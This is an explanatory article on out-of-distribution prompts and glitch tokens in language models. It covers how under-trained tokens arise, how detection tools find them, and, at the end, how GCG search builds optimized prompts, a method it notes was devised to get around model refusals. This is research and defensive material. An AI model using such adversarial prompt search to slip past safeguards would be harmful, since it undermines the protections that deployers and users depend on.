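# Prompts that make language models produce nonsense: how they are found and how far they transfer

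## What makes a prompt lie outside a model's training?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is and adding one. Developers turn such programs into assistants by training them further on conversations, so that they answer questions and ask for clarification when a message is unclear. Most prompts, the messages people send, resemble something in the training material, and the assistant behaves as its developers intended. A few unusual prompts make it misread a word it should repeat, loop over a phrase, or answer a message that nobody sent.

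Researchers call a prompt out-of-distribution when prompts like it were rare or absent in the training that shaped the behaviour in question. The definition is hard to apply because a prompt can be rare in several respects at once and a model goes through more than one stage of training.

### One message, from text to reply

When someone sends "What is 2 + 2?" to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run in August 2025, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the message into tokens, chunks of text that each have a number. The model receives these numbers instead of the letters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. In this method, as *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains it, the tokenizer has an ordered list of merge rules learned from a body of text. It starts with the smallest units and keeps joining neighbouring pairs, in the order of the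 rules, until no rule applies.

The message "What is 2 + 2?" becomes the numbers 4827 ("What"), 382 (" is", including the space), 220 (a space), 17 ("2"), 659 (" +", including the space), 220, 17, and one more for the question mark. Another tokenizer would split the text differently, so two models can receive different inputs from the same characters. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows that "2 + 2 = 4" is five tokens under GPT-3's tokenizer and seven under GPT-4o's, because the older tokenizer has a single token for a space followed by a 2.

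OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers that training adjusts. All later computation, through 36 layers, is arithmetic on these lists. If a token almost never appeared in training, its embedding may be close to arbitrary. This is the usual cause of glitch tokens, which are tokens that a model handles wrongly.

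The question must also be placed in a chat template, a set of hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. OpenAI (2025) documents the template for gpt-oss using the same question as its example. Token 200006 opens a message, the word "user" identifies the sender, token 200008 separates that header from the text, and token 200007 closes the message. The input ends with token 200006 again, followed by the word "assistant".

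The model continues from that point by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token partly at random, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In OpenAI's example, the output starts with a short working note (simple arithmetic, give the answer), followed by "2 + 2 = 4." and then token 200002, which makes the software stop.

A conversation with a chat model is a convention for formatting text that the model continues. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, stresses that a chat-trained model still just continues a sequence of tokens. The guide warns that if the markers that open the reply are missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of responding to it.

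### Two trainings of very different size

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In an example from Hugging Face's course page *Chat Templates*, a base model given "The weather today is" continues the sentence plausibly. Post-training then teaches the model to respond to messages as an assistant, such as by answering them or asking what the sender meant. Unusual prompts can disrupt this trained behaviour.

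OpenAI describes gpt-oss's pre-training text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The Allen Institute for AI discloses far more about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three stages in training the base model: general pre-training, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to long texts. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

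*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. If all 2.1 million examples averaged a thousand tokens each, they would total about 1/2,800 of the pre-training tokens.

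Because of this imbalance, a string may appear often in the pre-training data but have no counterpart in the conversations that taught the model how to reply. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is one way to find out which stage of training caused a failure. The Allen Institute makes this easier by releasing copies of its models saved after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to track changes between stages, including in a variant of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning.

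### Strange prompts, strange replies and faulty servers

Below, "nonsense output" means a reply that is incoherent, or one that is coherent but unrelated to what the user sent. Sensible and nonsensical prompts can each produce either sensible or nonsense output. Sensible replies to sensible prompts are ordinary, and nonsense replies to nonsensical prompts are unsurprising. The cases where a sensible prompt produces nonsense, or a nonsensical prompt produces a sensible reply, are more informative.

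An unreadable prompt can get a fluent, correct reply. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for strings that look like noise to people but carry the content of an ordinary passage. When such strings replaced the passage, a range of models could still answer plain-English questions about it. How odd a prompt looks to people is therefore poor evidence that it will make a model produce nonsense.

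Ordinary prompts can also produce gibberish, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (Inquirer Technology, 2024) described how ChatGPT began giving people invented words and incomplete sentences on 20 February 2024. Gizmodo quoted a user who said that replies started normally and then became incoherent. According to OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company began investigating at 11:40 p.m. and identified the problem within seven minutes; the status page showed normal operation at 7:14 the next morning.

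The cause was a bug that rewording the prompt would not have fixed. A change meant to improve the service introduced it in the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors, gave incorrect results on certain hardware configurations, so the system chose slightly wrong numbers and the words made no sense.

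A server can also apply the chat template incorrectly. Kundel points out in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that companies hosting gpt-oss must convert incoming messages into the model's format themselves, and a mistake in the conversion can spoil the reply to a harmless question. Before blaming a prompt, one therefore wants to see it fail repeatedly, preferably with more than one host, while similar prompts sent to the same server at the same time get sensible answers.

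### Four levels of unusualness

When the prompt causes the nonsense, it can be unusual in its tokens, their order, its form as a message, or its meaning.

Typos and stray punctuation change a prompt's tokens, since a misspelt word usually breaks into different, rarer chunks. A prompt can also have an unusual word order even when every word is common. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of change to make true and false statements less similar to what models had seen. To change the word order, they rearranged sentences to match the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

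A prompt can lie outside a model's training because of its form, meaning the kind of message it is. People send assistants questions, instructions and drafts to correct. They seldom send a lone closing bracket, a page footer or the second half of somebody else's conversation, though all of these are ordinary text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, argues that a shift away from a language model's training includes changes in the interaction protocol and goals as well as in the input text, which is broad enough to include differences in form.

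Finally, a prompt can be unusual in its meaning. Hugging Face's template guide gives an example: "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The question has common words, correct grammar and the usual format, and only the idea is strange. The model in the example, which had a system prompt (instructions from whoever deploys the model) to talk like a pirate, replied that helicopters are flying machines and that a human can't eat any. It behaved as it was trained to, even though the prompt's meaning was unusual.

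The levels overlap. A random string is unusual in its tokens, their order and its form, so when a model fails on such a string, the cause is hard to identify without varying one level while holding the others fixed.

### Measuring surprise

Perplexity is the usual measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

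where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after all the tokens before it. Take three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, their mean is 1.386, and the exponential of the mean is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Replace the last token with one of probability 1/1000 and the perplexity becomes 20.

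Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* cautions that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so values from different models are hard to compare. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a single very unlikely token may raise it only slightly, even if that token is what breaks the model. For example, if 99 tokens in a hundred-token message have probability 1/4 and one has probability one in a million, perplexity is about 4.5, up from 4 without the unlikely token.

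Haller and colleagues had a reason to use perplexity all the same: it can stand in for training data that nobody outside the developer can inspect. They checked it on an earlier OLMo model, whose pre-training text is public, and found that the model's perplexities correlated strongly with how often short word sequences from each statement occurred in that text. But their own results contain an exception. Translating statements into French or Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, and still it damaged the model's internal separation of true from false statements more than the other changes did. (They measured what went on inside the model; the replies may have been fine.)

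Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of whether a model can handle an input. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked a model during training and found that accuracy and perplexity improved together on familiar data. On out-of-distribution data, the saved copy with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

The most serious gap in perplexity as a measure is that people normally compute it on the string alone, ignoring the string's position in a conversation. In one failure of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the user's message was a line of dashes. Such lines are common in web pages and plain-text files, and after the first few dashes another is easy to predict, so perplexity is low. A line of dashes is rare as a user's entire message, though. One could instead score the dashes together with the markers around them, but whether that score meant anything would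 depend on what conversations the model had seen in post-training.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports a related failure. Instruction-tuned models gave much poorer answers when a request included a small constraint, but the base models did not. The poor answers were coherent rather than nonsensical. Unlikely text could not explain the failure, because full answers that respected the constraint were hardly unusual as text. Their perplexity under the base model was 1.15 times that of unconstrained answers for Llama models and 1.51 times for Mistral models.

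### When nobody can see the training data

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, strictly define data as out-of-distribution when they have vanishing probability under the training distribution. They concede that even defining this "is not obvious" for complex real-world data. It is nearly impossible for commercial models because companies disclose so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on disclosure, found that their average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

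Some researchers instead train a model on data they control, so they know what it contains. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, and then adds typos. Mészáros and colleagues go further and use formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One language contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so its strings obey two rules: the counts match, and the a's come first. A prompt like "bbaab" is unlike anything in that training data. No continuation can fix the order, but adding one more a makes the counts equal. If the model does that, it follows one rule even though the prompt broke the other, which Mészáros and colleagues call rule extrapolation.

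On this language a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, made the counts equal about 66% of the time, compared with 38% for the older LSTM design and 15% for choosing tokens at random. But in a language that requires an even number of a's and puts the b's first, the Transformer kept the surviving rule in only 7% of cases, against 50% for chance. It also did badly on familiar prompts in that language, so the low score can't be attributed to the novelty of the prompt. The models' scores are all inflated because each is the best accuracy reached during training.

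These are tiny models and toy strings, so they don't show how a commercial assistant will treat a divider. They do make clear that the training data don't define the right continuation of a prompt that has probability zero in training. The probability of a next token given a prompt is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the prompt, which in this case is zero over zero. The model still produces an output, which depends on its architecture and on which patterns were easiest for it to learn, and that output can be orderly rather than nonsensical.

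### Two kinds of transfer

A prompt's failure can transfer across wordings, which means it recurs when someone edits or rephrases the prompt and sends it to the same model, or across models, which means it recurs when someone sends the same prompt to a different model. Neither kind of transfer implies the other. A failure could depend on an exact string and still appear in several models that share a tokenizer, or it could recur under any paraphrase in one model and appear in no other.

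Whether a prompt is unusual in its tokens, its form or its meaning suggests which changes should stop the failure. If a single token is the cause, a synonym should fix it, as should a tokenizer that splits the word differently. If the form is the cause, swapping dashes for asterisks should change little, but adding a plain question underneath might well fix it. A failure caused by the meaning should survive a paraphrase and perhaps a translation. These predictions can be wrong. In Haller and colleagues' experiment, the French and Spanish sentences kept their meaning and were no less predictable to the model, but its internal representations of them still differed.

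## Why can a single token produce nonsense, and how are such tokens found?

A single token can make a model's reply go wrong, usually because developers set the vocabulary before they train the model. They build the vocabulary by running a merging procedure over a sample of text, then train the model, often on different text. A string may be common enough in the sample to become a token but hardly occur in the training text, which leaves its embedding close to arbitrary.

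### How an embedding stays untrained

Suppose the sample includes a web page on which one username occurs thousands of times. The procedure counts pairs of neighbouring pieces of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. Pairs from the username are repeatedly among the most frequent, so after several rounds the whole name becomes one token. The developers then train the model on a cleaner collection of text that leaves out such pages. The token never occurs in the training data, but anyone can still type the name into a prompt.

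Every token's embedding starts as a set of small random numbers. Each training step adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in one batch of text and leaves those of absent tokens unchanged, because absent tokens played no part in the predictions.

Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. If decay removes one part in ten thousand per step, an embedding that nothing else changes falls to less than 0.01% of its original size after 100,000 steps. So the username's embedding ends up either random or close to zero, and carries no information about the username either way.

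A model must also be able to write each token, and for this it has a second list of numbers per token, the output embedding. The model scores a candidate for the next token by multiplying the candidate's output embedding $u_i$ with its own internal state $h$, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A higher score means a higher probability $p_i$. In simplified form, one training step changes the output embedding by

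$$\Delta u_i=-\eta\,(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ was the right answer and 0 if it was not. For a token that is never the right answer, $y_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes $u_i$ away from $h$. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that all untrained tokens undergo similar updates and drift in a common direction, away from the model's average output state. In this way the model learns to give them very low probabilities.

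The model therefore has trouble repeating the username for two reasons. The token's input embedding doesn't identify the string, and its output embedding makes the model unlikely to write it. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same list of numbers for a token's input and output embeddings, an arrangement known as tied embeddings.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident. While developing a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen word, they wanted to know whether tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. They clustered the token embeddings of GPT models using k-means, which places a number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one.

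Many of the clusters made sense, but when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to each centre, they kept getting the same few odd strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the token includes the leading space), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were closest to.

They first guessed, wrongly, that the odd tokens had the smallest embeddings. They then found that many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. An embedding near the average is fairly close to all the others, which would explain why the same strings turned up at one cluster after another.

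The researchers learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then asked an instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each token in the vocabulary. A few thousand tokens looked suspect. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, it failed on 374. They judged about 133 of those "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". By 14 February 2023 the problem appeared to be fixed in ChatGPT, but it persisted in GPT-3.

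The models could have failed because of the tokens or because the strings were so strange. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) ran a test that distinguishes these explanations. They used two sizes of GPT-2, along with GPT-J, an independent model with the same tokenizer. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt showed three strings with their exact copies and then a fourth string for the model to copy. The fourth string was one of 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words or 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

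| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated (of 85) | English words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

Anomalous strings such as "quickShip" or a username failed because each reached the model as a single, poorly trained token. Nonsense strings are at least as strange, yet GPT2-small copied them slightly more reliably than English. The tokenizer cuts a nonsense string into short pieces that also occur in many other words, and the model can copy these one by one.

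A model's answer can also change from sensible to nonsensical when the same letters are split into different tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. It answered sensibly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When they deleted a space, so that the text contained the single token "TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry dishes.

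### Where the strings came from

Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that many of the strings looked like text from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. They guessed that OpenAI had used such text to make the vocabulary and then left it out of the training data. Others have since traced individual tokens to their sources.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, traces the GPT-2 token "@#&" to 25 files. In 24 of them, it appears one to four times as part of a censored swear word. The other file, a script for the Minecraft add-on ComputerCraft, contains it 3,299 times. The merging procedure counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one file can be enough to create a token.

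Land and Bartolo found the same thing in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code whose makers published the text used to build its tokenizer. Several very long tokens came from one document that runs placeholder Latin together to show how long a Java variable name can be. A list of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", which relates to Swiss German. Land and Bartolo suggest that developers could limit how much any single document contributes to the counts.

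Other faulty tokens are leftovers from merging. To build " TheNitromeFan", the procedure first had to build " TheNitrome", and it keeps both in the vocabulary. Whenever the full username occurs in a text, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the fragment appears only in the rare text that has " TheNitrome" without "Fan". Rumbelow and Watkins found families of such tokens. In one, "reportprint" is part of "embedreportprint", which is part of "cloneembedreportprint", which is part of "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat some of the longer tokens, it stopped at the first faulty fragment.

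The best evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's causes under-trained tokens comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were both trained on a text collection called The Pile. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but has different training data. When Land and Bartolo tested 993 suspect tokens in each model, they confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. In two models that use the GPT-2 tokenizer, they confirmed 49 of 999 in a medium-sized GPT-2 and 200 of 999 in GPT-J. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

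Small differences in how text is processed can also cause mismatches. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, perhaps because the developers removed these characters from the training text but not from users' prompts. The vocabulary of the Chinese-English model Yi contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled line breaks and left a stray "n" at the start of the next word.

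Developers have known about this problem since 2023, but recent models still have it. One is GPT-5, whose faulty tokens were discovered through the openly released gpt-oss.

### What the failures look like

Rumbelow and Watkins collected a wide range of replies from GPT-3. Some were evasive ("I can't hear you"), some were insults, and some spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter. When prompted to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model produced "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". The same prompt should have produced the same reply every time, because Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. They guessed that the model gave several continuations almost equal probabilities, so that tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic determined which one it produced.

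Li and colleagues went about it more systematically. They tested 182,517 tokens from three tokenizers on seven models, found 7,895 faulty ones, and had three authors independently sort the bad replies. They settled on five kinds:

- misspellings of the token, such as "werden" for the German word "wurden"
- refusals or statements that the model can't do the task
- unrelated or wrongly related words ("hallucinatory completion")
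- replies that repeat the request or ask for the string again
- random characters

Random characters are a more common failure than the famous one, in which a model asked to repeat a token gives an unrelated word instead. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, 72% of its replies were random characters, 24% repeated the question, and fewer than 1% were unrelated words. The failures of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, were spread more evenly, with 30% random characters, 27% repeated questions, 27% misspellings, and 16% unrelated words.

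Some of this difference comes from the vocabularies. Li and colleagues saw random characters in response to tokens without letters, and punctuation-only tokens make up 48% of GPT-4's faulty tokens but only 5% of Llama 2's. When reply length was not limited, replies to faulty tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for replies to normal tokens.

### Reading the embeddings

Testing every token in a vocabulary is slow, so researchers look for ways to narrow the search. Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose embeddings show signs of little or no training.

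If a model has separate input and output embeddings, they measure the length of each input embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Untrained ones should be short, because they have shrunk towards zero or stayed at a small initial value. For models with tied embeddings they use the common direction in which untrained tokens drift. They take some tokens that were certainly never trained, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later use, and average their output embeddings to get a reference $\bar u$. The score of token $i$ is its cosine distance from that reference:

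$$d_i=1-\frac{u_i\cdot\bar u}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar u\rVert}$$

Tokens with low scores are suspicious. A token scores 0 if its embedding points in exactly the reference direction, and 1 if the two are at right angles.

These calculations don't require running the model. Land and Bartolo then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test them with three prompts that make each token very easy to copy, for instance by repeating it many times. They confirm a token as under-trained only if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all three.

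When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo v1.7, 191 failed. Testing only the top-ranked 2%, or 993 tokens, would have caught 175 of these (92%). Because the model's training data are public, they could also compare the scores with how often each token occurred in the training text. The scores tracked frequency across the whole range, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. This is the most direct evidence that the scores measure how rare a token was in training.

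The scores alone are not enough to tell whether a token is faulty, since typically between 5% and 50% of a model's candidates failed the prompts. A model can also fail to repeat a token that appeared in its training. For example, AI21's model Jamba has a special token that marks the start of a text. The token's embedding shows clear signs of training, but the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million because it has only ever been an input.

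### Why closeness to the average is an unreliable sign

Anomalous tokens were discovered in 2023 because they were close to the average embedding, but this was not true in every model. Rumbelow and Watkins found that they were the closest tokens to the average in GPT2-small and GPT-J. In GPT2-xl they tended to be as far from it as possible, and the closest tokens were ordinary words such as " It", " That" and " There".

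The published distances suggest that, in all three models, the suspect tokens are almost equally far from the average, as one would expect if training had left them all in nearly the same condition. In GPT-J, the twenty tokens nearest the average are between 0.0618 and 0.0635 away from it, while the mean distance for the whole vocabulary is 1.00. In GPT2-small, the nearest tokens are between 1.530 and 1.537 away, and the mean is 3.39. In GPT2-xl, the twenty farthest tokens are between 3.321 and 3.340 away, and the mean is 1.84. The models differ in whether this group is nearer to the average than other tokens or farther from it.

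A plausible explanation for GPT-J is that it has separate input and output embeddings, so the input embeddings of unused tokens should be small. The average input embedding is also small, because trained embeddings point in many directions and largely cancel out, so the unused tokens end up near it. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so output updates also change those of unused tokens, which may not end up near the average.

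Tied embeddings can't explain why two sizes of GPT-2 came out opposite, however. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models may have started from different initial values, but they didn't test this. And even in GPT2-small there are apparent exceptions. "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity" are on their list of weird tokens and yet among the twenty farthest from the average. (They got onto the list by confusing GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so GPT2-small may handle them better.)

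The length of the embedding has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the developers applied weight decay. Land and Bartolo report that OLMo v1.7 applies decay to all embeddings, and its untrained tokens have embeddings near zero. The first version of OLMo had no decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. GPT-NeoX applies decay only to weights in use at that step, which leaves untrained embeddings short but not near zero. Comparing tokens with others known to be untrained is safer than comparing them with the average, because it works wherever the untrained group is in the space.

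### Clusters and activations

If faulty tokens lie close together, finding one should help to find others. Li and colleagues used this idea to build GlitchHunter. The tool links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space and uses a standard algorithm to divide the network into many small clusters. It then tests the model on a 5% sample of the tokens in each cluster. It keeps only the clusters in which the model fails on a sampled token, rebuilds the network from these, and repeats the process until it eliminates no more clusters.

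This took 41 to 124 minutes per model on eight open models, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues report that, on average, 99% of the tokens the tool flagged were faulty (its precision), and that it found 63% of all the faulty tokens (its recall).

The recall figure is open to doubt. A baseline that picks half of the vocabulary at random should catch about half of the faulty tokens, but its reported recall is 39%. The tool also did much worse when other groups ran it. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured a recall of 27% on five models, three of which Li and colleagues had not used.

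Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of faulty tokens in the values a model computes after the embedding. They recorded attention patterns and the values from MLP units while a model read a request to repeat a token. Attention patterns are the weights that the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes the current one, while MLP units process each position separately. In Llama 2, the MLP values for normal tokens clustered tightly, while those for faulty tokens were widely scattered. The differences were modest in the early layers and greatest in layers 19 to 31, near the output. A bad embedding thus seems to cause a disturbance that grows through the layers.

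Zhang and colleagues tested whether the disturbance affects the reply by pushing the MLP values for faulty tokens back towards the normal range. This repaired about half of the failures on average, so the abnormal values are at least part of how a bad embedding leads to a bad answer.

Their detection tool, GlitchProber, works in four steps:

1. It picks a tenth of the vocabulary at random and asks the model to repeat each token, which labels these tokens as normal or faulty.
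2. It compresses the recorded internal values for each token to 75 numbers.
3. It trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by these numbers and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary.
4. It asks the model to repeat every token that the classifier flags, and drops those that the model repeats correctly.

GlitchProber took between 43 and 141 minutes per model, compared with 64 to 825 for GlitchHunter and 620 to 3,575 for testing every token. The exhaustive test included spelling and counting as well as repetition, so the comparison overstates the faster tools' speed advantage. GlitchProber's average recall was 64%. Its precision was 100%, but its last step guarantees this by keeping only tokens that fail the test that defines a faulty token. The paper's abstract also gives an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. With that precision and recall, the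 F1 score can't be higher than 0.78, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

### Searching for indecision

All the signals so far depend on how a particular model stores its tokens. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's predictions. They hypothesize that a faulty token makes the model's prediction of the next token uncertain, as Rumbelow and Watkins had suspected when they saw replies change at temperature zero.

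Wu and colleagues ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and write the opening of its reply for it, up to the point where the token should come. They then compute the entropy of the model's prediction for that position:

$$H(t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid h(t))\,\log p(v\mid h(t))$$

Here $h(t)$ is the prompt with the token filled in, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $p(v\mid h(t))$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. If the model gives 97% to one token and 1% each to three others, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives 25% to each of the four, the entropy is about 1.39.

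Computing this for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner avoids that by moving through embedding space in small steps. It starts from one token, the pivot $c$, and computes both its entropy and the gradient, which describes how the entropy would change if the pivot's embedding changed slightly. With $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, it can then estimate the entropy of nearby tokens without running the model on them:

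$$\hat H(t)\approx H(c)+\nabla_e H(c)^{\top}(e_t-e_c)$$

The search estimates the entropy for each of the 32 nearest neighbours and tests the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest actual entropy becomes the new pivot. The estimate is a straight-line approximation that gets less accurate with distance. When Wu and colleagues ran the search over the whole vocabulary at once, it found far fewer faulty tokens.

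GlitchMiner counts a token as faulty only if the model fails to repeat it with each of three prompt templates, because a single template can itself cause failures. Among each method's first 2,000 candidates, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 faulty tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's embedding method and 83 for GlitchHunter.

GlitchMiner's advantage over the embedding method is modest and uneven. On Llama-2-7b-chat, it found 532 faulty tokens to the embedding method's 186, but on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, it found slightly fewer, 1,839 to 1,893. The embedding method also needs no gradients. Nobody tested the whole vocabulary with these three templates, so it is unknown what share of all the faulty tokens either method found.

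High entropy is also a sign of uncertainty rather than error. Wu and colleagues found higher average entropy for faulty tokens in all ten models, but a token that a model reliably mistakes for one particular word would have low entropy. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" over many attempts, and a search for high entropy could easily miss this kind of failure.

### How many tokens are faulty?

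Checking every token removes the risk that a shortcut misses some, so the accuracy of the results depends on the test. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed a testing framework called GlitchQuiz to do this in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. Their later paper on repairing tokens, *GlitchPatch*, describes how they apply it. The model must repeat the token byte for byte, spell it character by character in the right order, and count its characters exactly. A token that fails any of these tasks is classed as faulty. Testing a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens takes about 385,000 prompts.

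Published estimates of how many tokens are faulty differ enormously. Four groups have examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens.

| Source | What counted as a failure | Tokens tested | Faulty tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% with all three prompts | 639 likeliest candidates | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong token preferred with all three prompts | 2,000 likeliest candidates | 532 | 1.7% |
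| Li and colleagues | Wrong answer after several worked examples | All | About 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong answer to one plain request | All | 6,425 | 20% |

(The figure for Li and colleagues follows from their precision and recall. Land and Bartolo tested the base model and the others the chat version.)

The largest number is more than 300 times the smallest. Part of the gap comes from testing only the most likely candidates, but the tests also differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and some other token 40%. Land and Bartolo would count this as a pass, because 30% is far above their threshold, while Wu and colleagues would count it as a failure. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Several examples of exact copying show the form the answer should take, but in reply to a single plain request, a model may correct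 a word fragment or drop a leading space.

Adding tasks raises the count of faulty tokens further. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues found 11,733 tokens that failed repetition. The number rose to 16,579 when they included spelling and to 22,026 when they also included counting. Across ten models, between 12% and 20% of vocabulary entries failed at least one of the three tasks. Whether a wrong character count makes a token faulty is debatable, since a model receives token numbers, not letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so most of the failures must be related to the particular token.

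The broader definitions catch tokens that training did not neglect. Li and colleagues found that faulty tokens, by their definition, make up more than 2% of the text in three widely used collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to be rare in training data. One of their examples is the familiar word "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". There is no reason to expect that a prompt containing this word would make the model produce nonsense.

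Land and Bartolo's count is more useful than the broader counts to someone looking for prompts that make a model completely incoherent. In the models they examined, severely under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. This count is somewhat low because, as they acknowledge, some tokens pass their lenient test prompts but still cause trouble in ordinary use. The broader counts matter more to someone whose software relies on a model to copy product codes or variable names exactly, because even one wrong character is a failure.

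## How does a search program build a prompt that no person would write?

A researcher can test every token in a model's vocabulary, which has at most a few hundred thousand entries, but can't test every string of tokens. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible strings of 20 tokens. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^81 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

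Trying random strings is not much better. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) note in *Talking Nonsense* that models typically respond sensibly to a random string, by saying that the question makes no sense. Researchers therefore use programs that start from an arbitrary string and improve it step by step until it has a chosen effect. The result, called an optimized prompt, is often unreadable to people.

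### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The best-known program of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Its inventors published it in 2023 as a way around models' refusals, but it also works with a harmless target reply. One of Cherepanova and Zou's targets was "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." The program searches for a user message that makes the model reply with exactly this sentence.

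The program compares candidate prompts by their loss, which is the logarithm of the target's perplexity as a reply to the prompt. A lower loss means the model is more likely to reply with the target.

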